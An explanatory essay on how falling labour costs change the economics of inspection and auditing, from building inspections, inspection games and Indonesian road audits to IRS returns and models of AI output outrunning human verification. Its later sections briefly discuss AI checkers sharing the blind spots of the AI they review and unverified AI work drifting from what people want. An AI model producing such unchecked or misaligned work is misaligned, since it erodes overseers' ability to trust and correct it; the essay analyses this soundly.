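# The economics of verification and auditing when the cost of labour falls

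## What a check is made of and what it costs

Verification means establishing whether something meets a stated requirement. Building inspectors do this for houses, accountants for company books, testers for software and referees for mathematical proofs. Most of the work is skilled people reading, comparing and reasoning, and because they are expensive, whoever pays for checking has had to ration it. AI is making much of that labour cheap. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent work through physics calculations that typically take a world expert up to a day, at an average cost of under $3 each. But a check has other ingredients besides reasoning, and how far its price can fall depends on them.

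### The terms, on the example of one house

Suppose an electrician in Minnesota has just run cables through the open wall frames of a new house, and a city inspector comes to check whether the wiring follows the building code. The code and the plans for the house together form the specification, the exact statement of what a system must do, against which someone checks it. The inspection is verification in both the everyday and the engineering sense. NIST's *verification*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, follows the ISO 9000 quality standard and defines it as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a thing fulfils its specified requirements. Objective evidence is the expensive part because someone has to go and collect it.

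An audit is verification by someone other than the party responsible for the thing being checked, reported to people who rely on the result. The electrical inspection qualifies because the inspector ran none of the cables and the future owner relies on the result, though few people outside finance would call it an audit. The electrician has presumably checked the cables too, but that is only verification, because the electrician is responsible for the work. The AUASB, Australia's standard-setter for auditors, defines an "assurance engagement" using the same elements: a practitioner, a responsible party, criteria, evidence, and intended users other than the responsible party.

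Assurance means both justified confidence that a system is acceptable and the work that produces this confidence. It comes in degrees. The AUASB distinguishes "reasonable" assurance from "limited" assurance, where the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk of reaching the wrong conclusion. A buyer therefore chooses how much assurance to buy, and that choice presumably depends on the price.

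The inspector is trying to find out the ground truth, which is the actual condition of the building. People can easily confuse this with the inspector's verdict because the verdict carries so much legal weight, but approving a house changes its legal status and not its wiring. Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *Section 113 Inspections*, a building does not count as compliant until the inspecting authority approves it. Minnesota's rules add that approving a piece of work does not approve any violation in it.

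A verdict can differ from the ground truth in two ways. A miss is a real fault that a check fails to report, such as a damaged cable that the inspector passes. A false alarm is a reported fault that isn't real, as when the inspector condemns a sound junction box. A miss may come to light years later through a fire, or never. After a false alarm, the builder loses a day to pointless rework and is probably less willing to believe the inspector next time. An inspector who becomes stricter on the same evidence will miss fewer faults but raise more false alarms. Reducing both takes better evidence or better reasoning.

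Financial auditors have an official term for only one of these errors. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 200 (Updated October 2023)* (2023), the Irish version of the international standard on what an audit is for, defines "audit risk" to exclude the risk that an auditor objects to sound accounts, on the ground that this risk is ordinarily insignificant. That exclusion seems reasonable when a person thinks over each objection before raising it, but less obviously so when a tool can raise ten thousand objections in an afternoon.

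### Where the money goes

The most visible part of the inspection's cost is reading and reasoning. The inspector has to know the code, read the plans, compare both with what is on the wall, notice what is missing, and write up the findings.

An inspector also needs access to the house and a view of the cables, which is easy to get only while the walls are open. Minnesota Administrative Rules' *Inspections* (2015) requires the permit applicant to keep the work accessible and exposed until the official approves it, and whoever requests an inspection must provide the means of carrying it out. The official looks at foundation walls before anyone backfills around them, at wiring and plumbing before anyone covers them, and at certain plasterboard before anyone tapes the joints. Access costs almost nothing at these stages, but once the plasterboard is up, seeing a cable means tearing out part of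 the wall. If somebody does have to tear out material to let the inspector see, neither the official nor the city pays for it. Part of the cost of the check therefore never appears in the inspector's budget, and anyone who estimates the cost of inspection from that budget will overstate labour's share.

Physical evidence is a separate item because looking at a thing is often not enough to check it. Somebody has to put a tester on the circuit or crush a sample of the concrete, which takes manual work and instruments and sometimes destroys the sample.

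Waiting also costs money, and it has two sources. The first is the queue for an inspector. In Minnesota the builder may not go past each inspection point without approval, so a crew can stand idle until the inspector has a free morning. More inspectors, or cheaper ones, would shorten that queue. The second is the feedback delay, which is the time before anyone can tell whether a piece of work was right. Concrete takes weeks to harden and a foundation may take years to settle, however many inspectors there are. The feedback delay is often much longer than anyone is willing to hold up a building.

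Somebody also has to decide what counts as correct. For household wiring, a committee did most of this long ago, so the inspector can apply an existing code. Where no code exists, writing one can be the larger part of the job. Even a good code doesn't cover everything that matters, so engineers distinguish verification from validation, which NIST defines as confirming that a system serves its intended use. A house can satisfy every clause of the electrical code and still have switches that the wheelchair user about to move in can't reach.

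The last item is liability, meaning that someone is responsible if the verdict is wrong. It is easy to overlook until it is missing, as happened in Britain after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Private building inspectors had to carry insurance so that owners could claim compensation for faults an inspector had signed off, but many insurers stopped offering new contracts after the fire, according to the trade magazine Construction Management. A local-authority notice, CNC Building Control's *Approved Inspector Reversions* (2019), warned builders that an inspector without insurance could not carry out building control. Insurance Times cited a count by the inspectors' trade association that three firms, responsible for more than 5% of live UK construction projects, had ceased trading. These inspectors could no longer get insurance, though nothing suggests that they had become less competent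 or more expensive. Welsh Government's *Removal of criteria for Approved Inspector insurance (WGC 004/2022)* (2022) explains part of the remedy, a rule change that let inspectors look for cover on the open market instead of requiring them to have it under a government-approved scheme.

Of these costs, reading and reasoning is entirely cognitive labour. Deciding what counts as correct is partly cognitive labour. Drafting a requirement and looking for its loopholes is desk work, but choosing between two defensible requirements takes someone with the authority to choose. Access, physical evidence, waiting for outcomes and liability all involve some thinking, since somebody has to schedule the visit, interpret the meter and price the insurance, but most of their cost comes from other things.

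### What remains when labour gets cheap

Let s be the share of a check's total cost that goes on cognitive labour, and suppose this labour becomes k times cheaper while everything else keeps its price. The other costs, 1 − s, stay where they were. The labour cost shrinks from s to s/k. As a fraction of the old total, what remains is

(1 − s) + s/k

Suppose an inspection costs $1,000, of which $800 is labour, so s = 0.8. If labour becomes 100 times cheaper, the inspection costs 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of the old price, or $208, of which only $8 is labour. Even if labour were free, the inspection would still cost $200, or 20% of the old price. Computer engineers use the same arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only one part of it.

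| Labour's share of the cost (s) | Labour 10 times cheaper | Labour 100 times cheaper | Labour free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 20.8% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 14.5% | 5.95% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.99% | 1% |

In the row for s = 0.8, the first tenfold fall in the price of labour saves 72% of the original cost, the second saves another 7.2%, and all later falls together save less than 1%. After that, making the inspection cheaper means finding a cheaper way into the wall. In the column for labour 100 times cheaper, a check that was 99% labour costs about a fiftieth of what it did, while a check that was half labour still costs about half. So savings should be large where everything the checker needs is already on a computer, as with program code or a written proof, and much smaller where somebody has to drive to a site.

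The formula holds the other costs fixed, but cheap reasoning may change them. It could lower the cost of access by identifying the two walls worth opening, so that the other twenty can be left intact, or raise it by producing a long list of suspicions that each require opening a wall.

The other caution is that k has to be the fall in the price of labour that someone can rely on. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, found that an AI model's office work was 474 times cheaper than an expert's, but only 1.2 to 1.6 times cheaper once they counted the expert's time for reviewing and redoing it. If an inspection with s = 0.8 needed similar human review, about 70% of the old cost would remain even at k = 1.6, rather than a fifth.

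### Three kinds of limit

The formula describes checks that somebody already makes. Many other checks are never made, for various reasons, and cheap labour affects those reasons differently.

Some checks are possible but cost more than they are worth, so cheaper labour can make them worth doing. A contractor on a large building may keep tens of thousands of site photographs, and an engineer could compare every one with the plans, but nobody pays for that. For a long time, proving mathematically that a program meets its specification also cost more than it was worth, but its price too is now falling.

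Other checks face an evidence limit because they need evidence that depends on time, physical tests or access, which labour cannot replace. Examples include checking whether a foundation will stay level through ten winters, or checking any claim about failures so rare that only years of operation would reveal them. An engineer can calculate a good prediction for the foundation, but it rests on assumptions about the soil that more calculation will not test.

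A check faces a logical limit when either no general procedure can settle the question or nobody can say precisely what the checker should check. The standard example of the first case is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. A planning rule that a new house must be "in keeping with the neighbourhood" is an example of the second, because two careful inspectors can agree on every measurement of the house and still disagree about whether it complies.

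A rough way to tell which limit applies is to imagine that labour is free and see whether the obstacle remains. The answer can depend on what people did before the check. An inspector who may not open a wall faces an evidence limit when checking a cable behind finished plasterboard. If the builder had photographed every wall before closing it, much of the problem would instead be a budget limit, because someone would have to be paid to look at the pictures.

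Auditors independently arrived at a similar division. IAASA gives three sources for the "inherent limitations" that prevent an audit from reaching certainty. First, some items in a company's accounts, such as estimates, allow a range of acceptable judgments that further audit procedures cannot remove, which is close to a logical limit. Second, managers may withhold information and the auditor has no power of search, which is an evidence limit. Third, the audit has to finish within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. The match is imperfect. IAASA also lists forged documents under evidence, and says auditors are neither trained nor expected to be experts in authenticating them. That seems at least partly a budget limit, since cheap labour might supply the expertise. The third source is not purely about money either, because financial information loses value as it ages.

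When price is the only thing preventing a check, cheaper labour can make it feasible without any new capability. Suppose the $1,000 inspection, of which $800 is labour, is worth $300 to the owner of the house. The owner would not buy it at the old price, but would once labour costs less than an eighth as much, because the total then falls below $300. If the inspection were worth only $150, even free labour would not be enough, because access, testing and insurance would still cost $200.

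The questions are how much more checking people will do as the price of its labour approaches zero, which things will become verifiable for the first time, and what will still prevent people from verifying the rest.

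## How much checking people buy when its price falls

Electricians, taxpayers, borrowers and village officials tend to behave better when they expect a check, so much of the benefit of checking comes before the check takes place, or without it taking place at all. As a result, although people generally buy more of a good when it gets cheaper, they may respond to cheaper inspections by buying more of them, the same number or even fewer. The outcome depends on how the people being inspected respond and on whether the inspector can make a believable promise about inspections.

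### Few checks and large penalties

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), a reprint of the 1968 paper that largely founded the economics of law enforcement, treats an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of conviction and the size of the penalty. For a passenger who rides a train without a ticket, a $100 fine with a 10% chance of conviction costs $10 on average, and so does a $1,000 fine with a 1% chance. A passenger who cares only about the average will treat the two alike, but the railway needs far fewer inspectors with the $1,000 fine. Becker concluded that when offenders care only about the average, society loses least by pushing the chance of conviction towards zero and raising the penalty to match. The argument is stronger if people dislike risk, because a rare large fine then deters them more than a frequent small one with the same average.

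Railways don't fine people a million dollars, and Becker gave some of the reasons. Juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is very high. Data on US felonies also suggested that the chance of conviction deterred offenders more than the severity of punishment did. In Becker's theory, this means that offenders like risk, so rare, harsh penalties work badly on them. Society may also object to punishing a few people very heavily for what most others get away with.

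The size of penalties is also limited because nobody can pay more than they own, and because a thief would have little reason to leave a witness alive if theft carried the same penalty as murder. A mistaken fine of $100 is a nuisance to an innocent passenger, but one of $100,000 is ruinous, so larger penalties require more careful verdicts, which cost more to reach.

Harsh penalties save on inspectors, so they are less necessary when inspectors are cheaper. Becker found that better police technology lowers the best penalty but may raise or lower the best rate of detection. Cheaper policing reduces the cost of raising the chance of catching any given offender, which favours more detection. It also reduces the cost of dealing with each additional offence, so society loses less by tolerating some offences, which favours less detection. The ambiguity disappears if catching and convicting people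 costs nothing and the punishment is a fine, because the authorities can then catch everybody and charge each offender for the harm done.

In the 1960s, wages made up 85–90% of American police costs, according to a government figure that Becker quotes. Even so, cheap reasoning would leave much of this cost in place, because it doesn't replace driving around, standing guard or arresting people.

### When the inspector responds too

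Becker's passenger treats the chance of meeting an inspector like the chance of rain, which doesn't depend on who is carrying an umbrella. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, called this mistake the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. Inspectors check more where they expect violations and less where they expect none, so the chance of an inspection depends on their decisions.

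Game theorists study this with a model called the inspection game. Suppose a contractor can save g by leaving a fire seal out of a wall. If the inspector looks, the contractor has to put the seal in and ends up worse off by F. An inspection costs c. If the seal stays missing, the people the inspector works for lose D on average.

| | Contractor fits the seal | Contractor leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
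| Inspector looks | Contractor 0, inspector −c | Contractor −F, inspector −c |
| Inspector stays away | Contractor 0, inspector 0 | Contractor +g, inspector −D |

As long as c is smaller than D, no fixed pair of choices can last. If the inspector always looked, the contractor would fit every seal, and looking would waste money. If the inspector then stopped looking, the contractor would start leaving seals out, and the inspector would have reason to look again. In the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

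Let p be the share of seals that the inspector checks. Leaving out a seal brings the contractor (1 − p)g − pF on average, and fitting it brings 0. These are equal when

p = g/(g + F)

Let q be the share of seals that the contractor leaves out. Looking costs the inspector c, and staying away costs qD on average. These are equal when

q = c/D

The price of an inspection appears in the formula for the violation rate but not in the one for the inspection rate. Suppose g is $10, F is $90 and D is $1,000. At $100 per inspection, the inspector checks 10% of the seals and the contractor leaves out 10%. If the price falls to $10, the inspector still checks 10%, but the contractor leaves out only 1%. Inspecting is now worthwhile at a lower rate of cheating, so the contractor has to cheat less to avoid provoking more inspections. Spending on inspections falls from $10 to $1 per seal, and the loss from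 undetected missing seals falls from $90 to $9. Counting inspections would not reveal these benefits, because the inspection rate stays the same.

The price affects the amount of checking only at $1,000, which is the most an inspection could save. If an inspection costs more than that, the inspector never looks and the contractor never fits a seal. Once the price drops just below $1,000, the inspection rate jumps from zero to 10% and stays there however far the price falls.

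Penalties also work differently here than in Becker's account. Tsebelis proved that a larger penalty lowers the rate of enforcement but leaves the violation rate unchanged. In the example, raising F from $90 to $190 would halve inspections to 5%, but the contractor would leave out as many seals as before. Tsebelis also proved that rewarding people for obeying the law has the same result.

The model so far assumes that an inspector who checks a seal always finds the fault. If a check catches only a share d of real faults, the inspection rate becomes g/(d(g + F)) and the violation rate c/(dD). An inspector who overlooks half the missing seals has to check 20% of all seals instead of 10%, and at $100 per inspection the contractor leaves out 20% of them. Better detection reduces both inspections and violations. With these penalties, an inspector who overlooks more than 90% of faults cannot deter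 the contractor even by checking every seal, no matter how cheap the checks are.

Real people follow this logic only partly. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) had 200 laboratory subjects play either citizens, who could steal from each other, or inspectors, who could pay to detect thieves. In the model, a stronger incentive to inspect has much the same effect as a lower price. In the experiment it reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but it also led to more inspections, which the theory does not predict.

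The evidence on penalties is more mixed. A 2009 experiment by Rauhut supported the prediction that harsher punishment reduces inspections, not crime. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) concludes from two laboratory studies that punishment does deter crime, because people's strategic reasoning is limited. *Does Punishment Matter?*, a reply to Tsebelis that rebuilds the game from mainly British research on offending, also finds that severity may deter, though less reliably than incentives for people who obey the law. So when checking gets cheaper, the most likely result is probably fewer violations and somewhat more checking, with violations falling more than the number of inspections would suggest.

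### An inspector who can keep a promise

The inspector in the example could do much better by publicly committing to a checking rate in advance. Suppose the inspector commits to checking slightly more than 10% of the seals, chosen at random. Leaving out a seal now loses the contractor money on average, so the contractor fits them all. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a general version of this result, in which the inspector commits to the same rate as in the equilibrium without commitment and the other side obeys.

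| | Inspection costs $100 | Inspection costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment: seals checked | 10% | 10% |
| No commitment: seals left out | 10% | 1% |
| No commitment: total cost per seal | $100 | $10 |
| Commitment: seals checked | just over 10% | just over 10% |
| Commitment: seals left out | none | none |
| Commitment: total cost per seal | about $10 | about $1 |

The total cost in the table includes inspections and the damage from missing seals. Committing to inspections saves $90 per seal at the old price but only $9 at the new one, so cheap inspections can partly make up for an inspector's inability to commit. If the inspector can already commit, a lower price reduces the bill but doesn't reduce violations any further.

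Commitment also changes which checks are worth making. An inspector who can't commit would pay at most $1,000 for an inspection that prevents a $1,000 loss, but one who can commit would pay up to almost $10,000, because checking one seal deters cheating on about ten. Some checks that seem too expensive one at a time may therefore already be worth buying as a policy.

When a promise to inspect succeeds, everyone obeys and the inspector finds nothing, so whoever pays for the inspections will wonder why they continue. An auditor paid by the company under audit has further reasons to go easy. Von Stengel's remedy is to schedule inspections with a randomising device, something like a roulette wheel, whose odds outsiders can verify. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this arrangement "leadership" in their survey of the field, *Inspection games*, and consider it a natural fit for inspection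 problems.

Inspectors often have a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer time, as when they guard nuclear material against theft. Von Stengel's formulas show how much each additional visit reduces a violator's expected gain. Suppose there are ten periods, the violator plans one violation, and the penalty for getting caught equals the gain from getting away with it. With one visit, the violator can expect 82% of the full gain. With five visits this falls to 20%, and with nine to about 0.1%. So if cheaper labour lets an inspectorate double its visits from five to ten, the extra five remove only the remaining 20%.

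### Why lenders audit only when borrowers default

An investor in someone else's business has a similar problem, because only the owner knows how well the business did. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend asked what contract the two should sign if the investor can find out only by paying for an audit. This is called the problem of costly state verification. Under certain assumptions, the best contract is ordinary debt, in which the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender audits only if the borrower fails to pay it.

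The reasoning has three steps. First, a borrower who is not audited must owe the same amount whatever the business earned, because otherwise it would always report the result that required the lowest payment. Second, a borrower who is audited must not owe more than this fixed sum, or it would claim a different result and pay the fixed sum instead. Third, audits cost money, so the contract should cause as few as possible. If the lender takes everything after a default, the fixed sum can be lower, which leaves fewer defaults to audit.

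Suppose a borrower needs $36,000 for a venture that will bring in anything from nothing to $200,000, with every amount equally likely. Let R be the fixed repayment and c the cost of an audit, both in thousands of dollars. The lender breaks even when

R − R²/400 − cR/200 = 36

The second term is the average shortfall from defaults, and the third is the average audit bill. If an audit costs $20,000, the repayment is about $45,800 and the lender audits 23% of loans. If audits are free, the repayment falls to $40,000 and the lender audits 20%. Under a debt contract, cheaper audits lead to slightly fewer audits because borrowers owe less and default less often.

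But cheaper audits also weaken the reason for using debt. The investor could instead take a share of the proceeds and audit every time. With $20,000 audits, the investor would need 56% of the proceeds to break even, and the audit bill would be $20,000 per venture, compared with an average of about $4,600 under debt. With $200 audits, the investor would need only 36.2%, and the audit bill would be about $160 higher than under debt. Many borrowers would pay $160 to have an investor who shares the loss after a poor year instead of a lender who takes everything. Under that arrangement, every venture would be audited, compared with a fifth of them under debt.

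Whether this happens in practice depends on more than the price of an audit. People also use debt for reasons of tax and control, and Townsend's result does not generally hold when there are several investors or when the borrower runs several risky projects at once. The model also assumes that an audit reveals the truth. If the borrower has hidden the proceeds in cash, the investor is limited by the available evidence, and a cheaper accountant won't help much.

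In Townsend's model, the lender audits every default. The economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that a lender who can choose at random which reports to audit will generally do better when the borrower dislikes risk, and that plain debt is then no longer the best contract. The arithmetic is the same as for the fire seals. If a lie would gain the borrower $10,000 when unaudited and lose them $90,000 when audited, auditing just over 10% of reports is enough to keep the borrower honest.

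However, a bankrupt borrower may have nothing left to lose, so the lender needs another way to deter lying. In Mookherjee and Png's solution, a borrower found honest in an audit receives a reward, and the prospect of losing the chance of this reward helps deter lying. The lender must still audit as promised, even though the audits never catch anyone if the contract works.

### An audit of every road

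*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested the effect of more auditing in 608 Indonesian villages in the early 2000s. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme, typically about $8,800 per village. Officials could steal by billing for rocks that never arrived or for labour that villagers had donated. The government audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly selected subdistricts (groups of neighbouring villages), containing 283 of the villages, where officials learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited.

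To get a more accurate record than the official accounts, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and measure the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Because some sand always blows off the truck, Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost without theft.

About 27.7% of the spending on the road was missing in villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected to be audited for certain. The estimated effect ranges from about 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the statistical method and on whether the figures include extras such as culverts. The smallest estimate could be due to chance. Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction did about as well as those they visited only afterwards, so the threat of an audit seems to have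 mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

A surprising amount of theft remained even when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural. Half the villages kept their daily ledgers improperly, and 17% lacked some receipts. A missing receipt looks suspicious but does not prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted, so the chance of punishment remained low. Olken estimated that audits reduced missing spending to about 6% in villages where the head faced an election within two years and so had more to fear from an embarrassing public meeting.

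Some officials may also have turned to nepotism. The auditors examined the accounts and the road, but not who got jobs on it. In villages that were certain to be audited, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the project, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely, compared with an average of 30% across households. Officials might have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work. Olken thinks nepotism is the more likely explanation, partly because officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs, but calls the evidence suggestive.

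In some villages, Olken's team also tried a cheaper kind of labour by handing out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%. The invitations reduced the theft of wages, but total missing spending hardly changed. Workers had a personal reason to make sure they got paid, but everyone could leave counting the rocks to someone else. The villagers' time cost the government almost nothing, so price does not explain why they checked so little.

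Each audit cost $335, or about $500 including villagers' time and the economic cost of raising the taxes to pay for it. Olken estimated that raising the audit rate from 4% to 100% produced a net benefit of about $245 per village, chiefly because roads with more material in them last longer. He suggests that a rate of 25% or 50% might have been more cost-effective, because each additional audit may deter less theft but cost the same. Removing the theft that remained at 100% would have taken stronger evidence or stronger penalties. The holes the engineers dug provided better evidence than the auditors' paperwork, but digging them required a visit to the village.

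### Tax audits that pay for themselves

Individuals who underreported their income in the mid-2010s left roughly $300 billion in tax unpaid, according to an estimate by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, quoted in the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Comparative Returns on IRS Audits by Income Groups*. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) used the agency's internal accounts and audit records to work out how much another dollar of auditing brings in. It brings in more than $12 when spent on taxpayers in the top 10% by income and $5 when spent on those below the median.

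Most of this money comes from the extra tax people pay in the years after an audit. Two of the four economists on the study, Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025), put the average initial return at $2.17 per dollar for tax years 2010–2014, and at $3.20 for taxpayers between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles. To measure the later effect, the team used audits that the IRS had assigned at random, so that any later difference between audited and unaudited people would reflect the audit and not the reasons for choosing them. The extra tax in later years added at least three times the initial revenue. This is also deterrence, but of the people audited rather than the neighbours who hear about it.

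Boning and colleagues also examined whether additional audits would be worth as much as existing ones. The number of audits fell by 40% between tax years 2010 and 2014, which allowed them to look at the audits at the margin. These brought in about as much revenue as the average audit and cost less, because of economies of scale. Within that range, there was no sign of the diminishing returns that Olken suspected in Java, even though one might expect an agency to audit the most promising tax returns first. This doesn't contradict Olken, because the IRS audits only a small fraction of tax returns, while the audit rate in his villages rose to 100%.

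Most of the $12 returned for each $1 spent on audits moves from a taxpayer to the government, so it is not a gain for society in the way that a longer-lasting road is. The relevant comparison is with other ways of raising the same money, and Boning and colleagues found that audits reduce people's welfare less.

Some IRS audits bring in $12 for every dollar spent, but the agency makes far fewer of them than would pay for themselves because it can't spend what it collects and has to work within the budget that Congress sets. With a fixed budget, the amount of checking depends directly on its price. An agency that can afford to audit 1% of returns could audit 10% if each audit cost a tenth as much. The gain might be largest for high-income taxpayers, whose audits take the most labour.

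This assumes that the budget stays the same. *Doubling down on cuts to the IRS is bad*, an article from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, reports that the congressional budget deal for 2024 brought forward a $10 billion cut to tax enforcement, despite the evidence that audits of high earners more than pay for themselves. A legislature that cuts audits when they return $12 for every dollar spent may not want more of them even if the return rises to $100.

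## When work becomes cheaper to produce than to check

In desk work, cheaper labour lowers the cost of each check but also adds to the number of things that need checking, because an AI system that can review a program or a legal brief can usually write one too. Village roads are different, because Indonesia doesn't build more of them when auditors get cheaper.

In the example of the $1,000 house inspection, $200 of the cost remained even when labour was free. Inspecting five times as many houses would therefore cost as much in total as before, and inspecting ten times as many would cost twice as much. Programmers and researchers can increase their output by that much, although builders can't.

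### A model with two costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe an economy in which AI can do more and more of the work, while people's capacity to verify it limits how much of it is useful. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual work.) Every task in their model has two costs. One is the cost of having AI do it:

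cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

H measures how complicated the task is, K is computing power, A is public knowledge, and P is private knowledge such as a company's own records. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. The other is the cost of having a person verify the result:

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the expert's wage, t is the feedback delay and S is the expert's experience. The delay is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment in a young company. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay as a cost, however few hours the expert spends reading, because they treat the expert as answerable for the work until the result is known. Experience lowers the cost because a veteran can often foresee how the work will turn out.

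AI takes over a task when automating it costs less than the human wage. A person verifies the result if checking costs less than B, the most anyone will pay to have the task checked. These two conditions sort tasks into four zones. In an invented example, an expert earns $500 a day and has an experience level of 10, so each day of feedback delay costs $50. B is $200, and each task would take a person one day.

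| Task | Cost to automate | Feedback delay | Cost to verify | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program that sorts invoices | $2 | 1 day | $50 | Safe industrial |
| Set the prices in a three-year contract | $20 | 1,000 days | $50,000 | Runaway risk |
| Hang a door | $5,000 | 1 day | $50 | Human artisan |
| Make peace between two departments | $5,000 | 400 days | $20,000 | Pure tacit |

The verifiable share is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply and people can also afford to verify. In the table, only the invoice program meets both conditions, so the verifiable share is 25%. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Each of those two shares is 50% here, so the gap is zero, even though AI is setting contract prices that nobody checks.

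So the gap can be misleading. If a robot could hang the door for $50, the gap would rise to 25 percentage points without any more work going unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from the size of the runaway risk zone. The gap matches that size only once AI can do practically everything cheaply.

The model also includes a formula for the harm that unchecked work does:

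harmful output = (1 − τ) × (1 − v) × L

L is the amount of AI work, v is the share of it that people verify, and τ is its "alignment", which one can read as the share that does what people wanted. With 1,000 units of work, 75% of it verified and 90% of it good, 250 units go unverified, of which 25 are harmful and 225 are good. The 225 good units also add nothing to production, because in the model, AI work is productive only if someone can verify it. This condition seems too strict. A correct translation is useful to its reader even if nobody checked it, although the reader then has less reason to rely on it.

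Catalini and colleagues expect experts to check samples once there is too much AI work to read in full. Sampling achieves less here than with the fire seals, where the penalty gave the contractor a reason to comply. A penalty doesn't do this for an AI system that makes honest mistakes, so reading 10% of its code finds about 10% of the mistakes at best. The sample still gives an estimate of the error rate, which lets a company reject a bad batch. A penalty can also still deter a company from using code it hasn't checked.

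### How much follows from the assumptions

In Catalini and colleagues' model, a programmer who reads a piece of code to see whether it gives the right answer is doing verification. Once a unit test, a small program that checks this automatically, can do the job, they consider the check "immediately economically reclassified as execution", which is their word for production. Human verification is then whatever part of checking nobody has managed to measure and automate. It would remain the bottleneck by definition even if machines did 99% of what reviewers do today. A company needs to know how large that remaining part is, which it can't learn from the definition.

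The widening gap also depends on the assumption that computing power appears in the formula for automating a task but not in the one for verifying it. Catalini and colleagues also consider dropping this assumption by letting companies choose between a human check and an AI check whose cost falls as computing power grows. Verification then gets cheaper along with production, and the measured gap closes. If AI could review anything for $10, all four tasks in the table would count as verifiable.

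The paper's best argument against relying on AI checkers is that they would create false confidence, because they may have the same blind spots as the AI whose work they check. In the model, relying on them multiplies the rate at which AI drifts away from what people want by a factor "much greater than one". But this factor is assumed rather than estimated, so the strength of the argument depends on the evidence that AI checkers' errors overlap with those of the AI they check.

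The feedback delay is probably the stronger part of their case. An AI can review the contract prices today, but customers will take three years to show whether the prices were right. The delay limits the evidence available to any reviewer, human or AI, while the expert's wage limits how much checking the budget covers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes nearly the same distinction between an "economic blind spot", where verification costs too much, and a "structural" one, where no budget is enough. It also allows for easy cases such as mathematical proofs, where people can check a result without understanding how the AI found it. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theoretical paper on how companies adopt AI agents, similarly predicts that the obstacle will shrink wherever checking is hard only because nobody has invested in the tools.

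AI checks are already cheap in dollars. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system that selects the best of several AI attempts at a long task, for $1.44 or $3.92 per task depending on the model. But checking can still take much more computation than production. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports on an AI agent that improves itself and then tests the result. In one run, working out the improvement took about 15,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, while testing it took about 45 million, or 3,000 times as many. Neither step involved human time. One run isn't enough to establish a typical ratio, but it shows that checking can take more resources than production even without slow human readers.

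Cheap labour can also produce misleading evidence. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets with very capable AI, gives the example of AI-written certificates of authenticity. If buyers can no longer tell good certificates from bad ones, authentic and fraudulent goods sell for the same price. A buyer who wants to tell the goods apart then has to check the certificate as well as the goods.

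### Whether judgement is scarcer than checking

Other economists think the scarce human contribution is judgement. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) distinguish two kinds. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice that something could be improved. Payoff judgement is the ability to know what to do in a given situation, as when a physician chooses a treatment after a diagnosis. The idea of payoff judgement goes back to their 2018 paper *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, which defines judgement as working out what each outcome is worth.

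Their first example is a product designer who works in rounds. In each round the designer spots a possible improvement with probability γ and gains M from making it, after subtracting the cost of the effort. The process ends when the designer has no more ideas. Its expected value is

V = γM / (1 − γ)

Suppose M is $100. A designer with γ = 0.5 can expect a total of $100, and one with γ = 0.9 can expect $900. A tool that doubles M adds $100 for the first designer and $900 for the second, so better tools make good judgement more valuable. They generally make payoff judgement more valuable too, unless they lead people to cut their effort too far. To automate a job completely, someone has to specify all the judgement in advance, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that full automation may become less likely as the tools improve.

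Catalini and colleagues reply first that they expect AI to acquire both kinds of judgement as more decisions and their results become data. This is a forecast, and the feedback delay they themselves emphasise counts against it, because decisions that take years to play out produce little data to learn from. Their second, stronger reply is that a manager with excellent judgement can assess the work of one AI agent but may not have the hours to assess a hundred. The designer in the example never faces this problem, because finding out whether an improvement worked takes no effort, although making it does.

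How much cheaper checking can achieve depends on which side of this disagreement is right. AI reviewers could relieve a shortage of hours if their verdicts are reliable, but they would help less with a shortage of judgement, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a good result before anyone can check for one.

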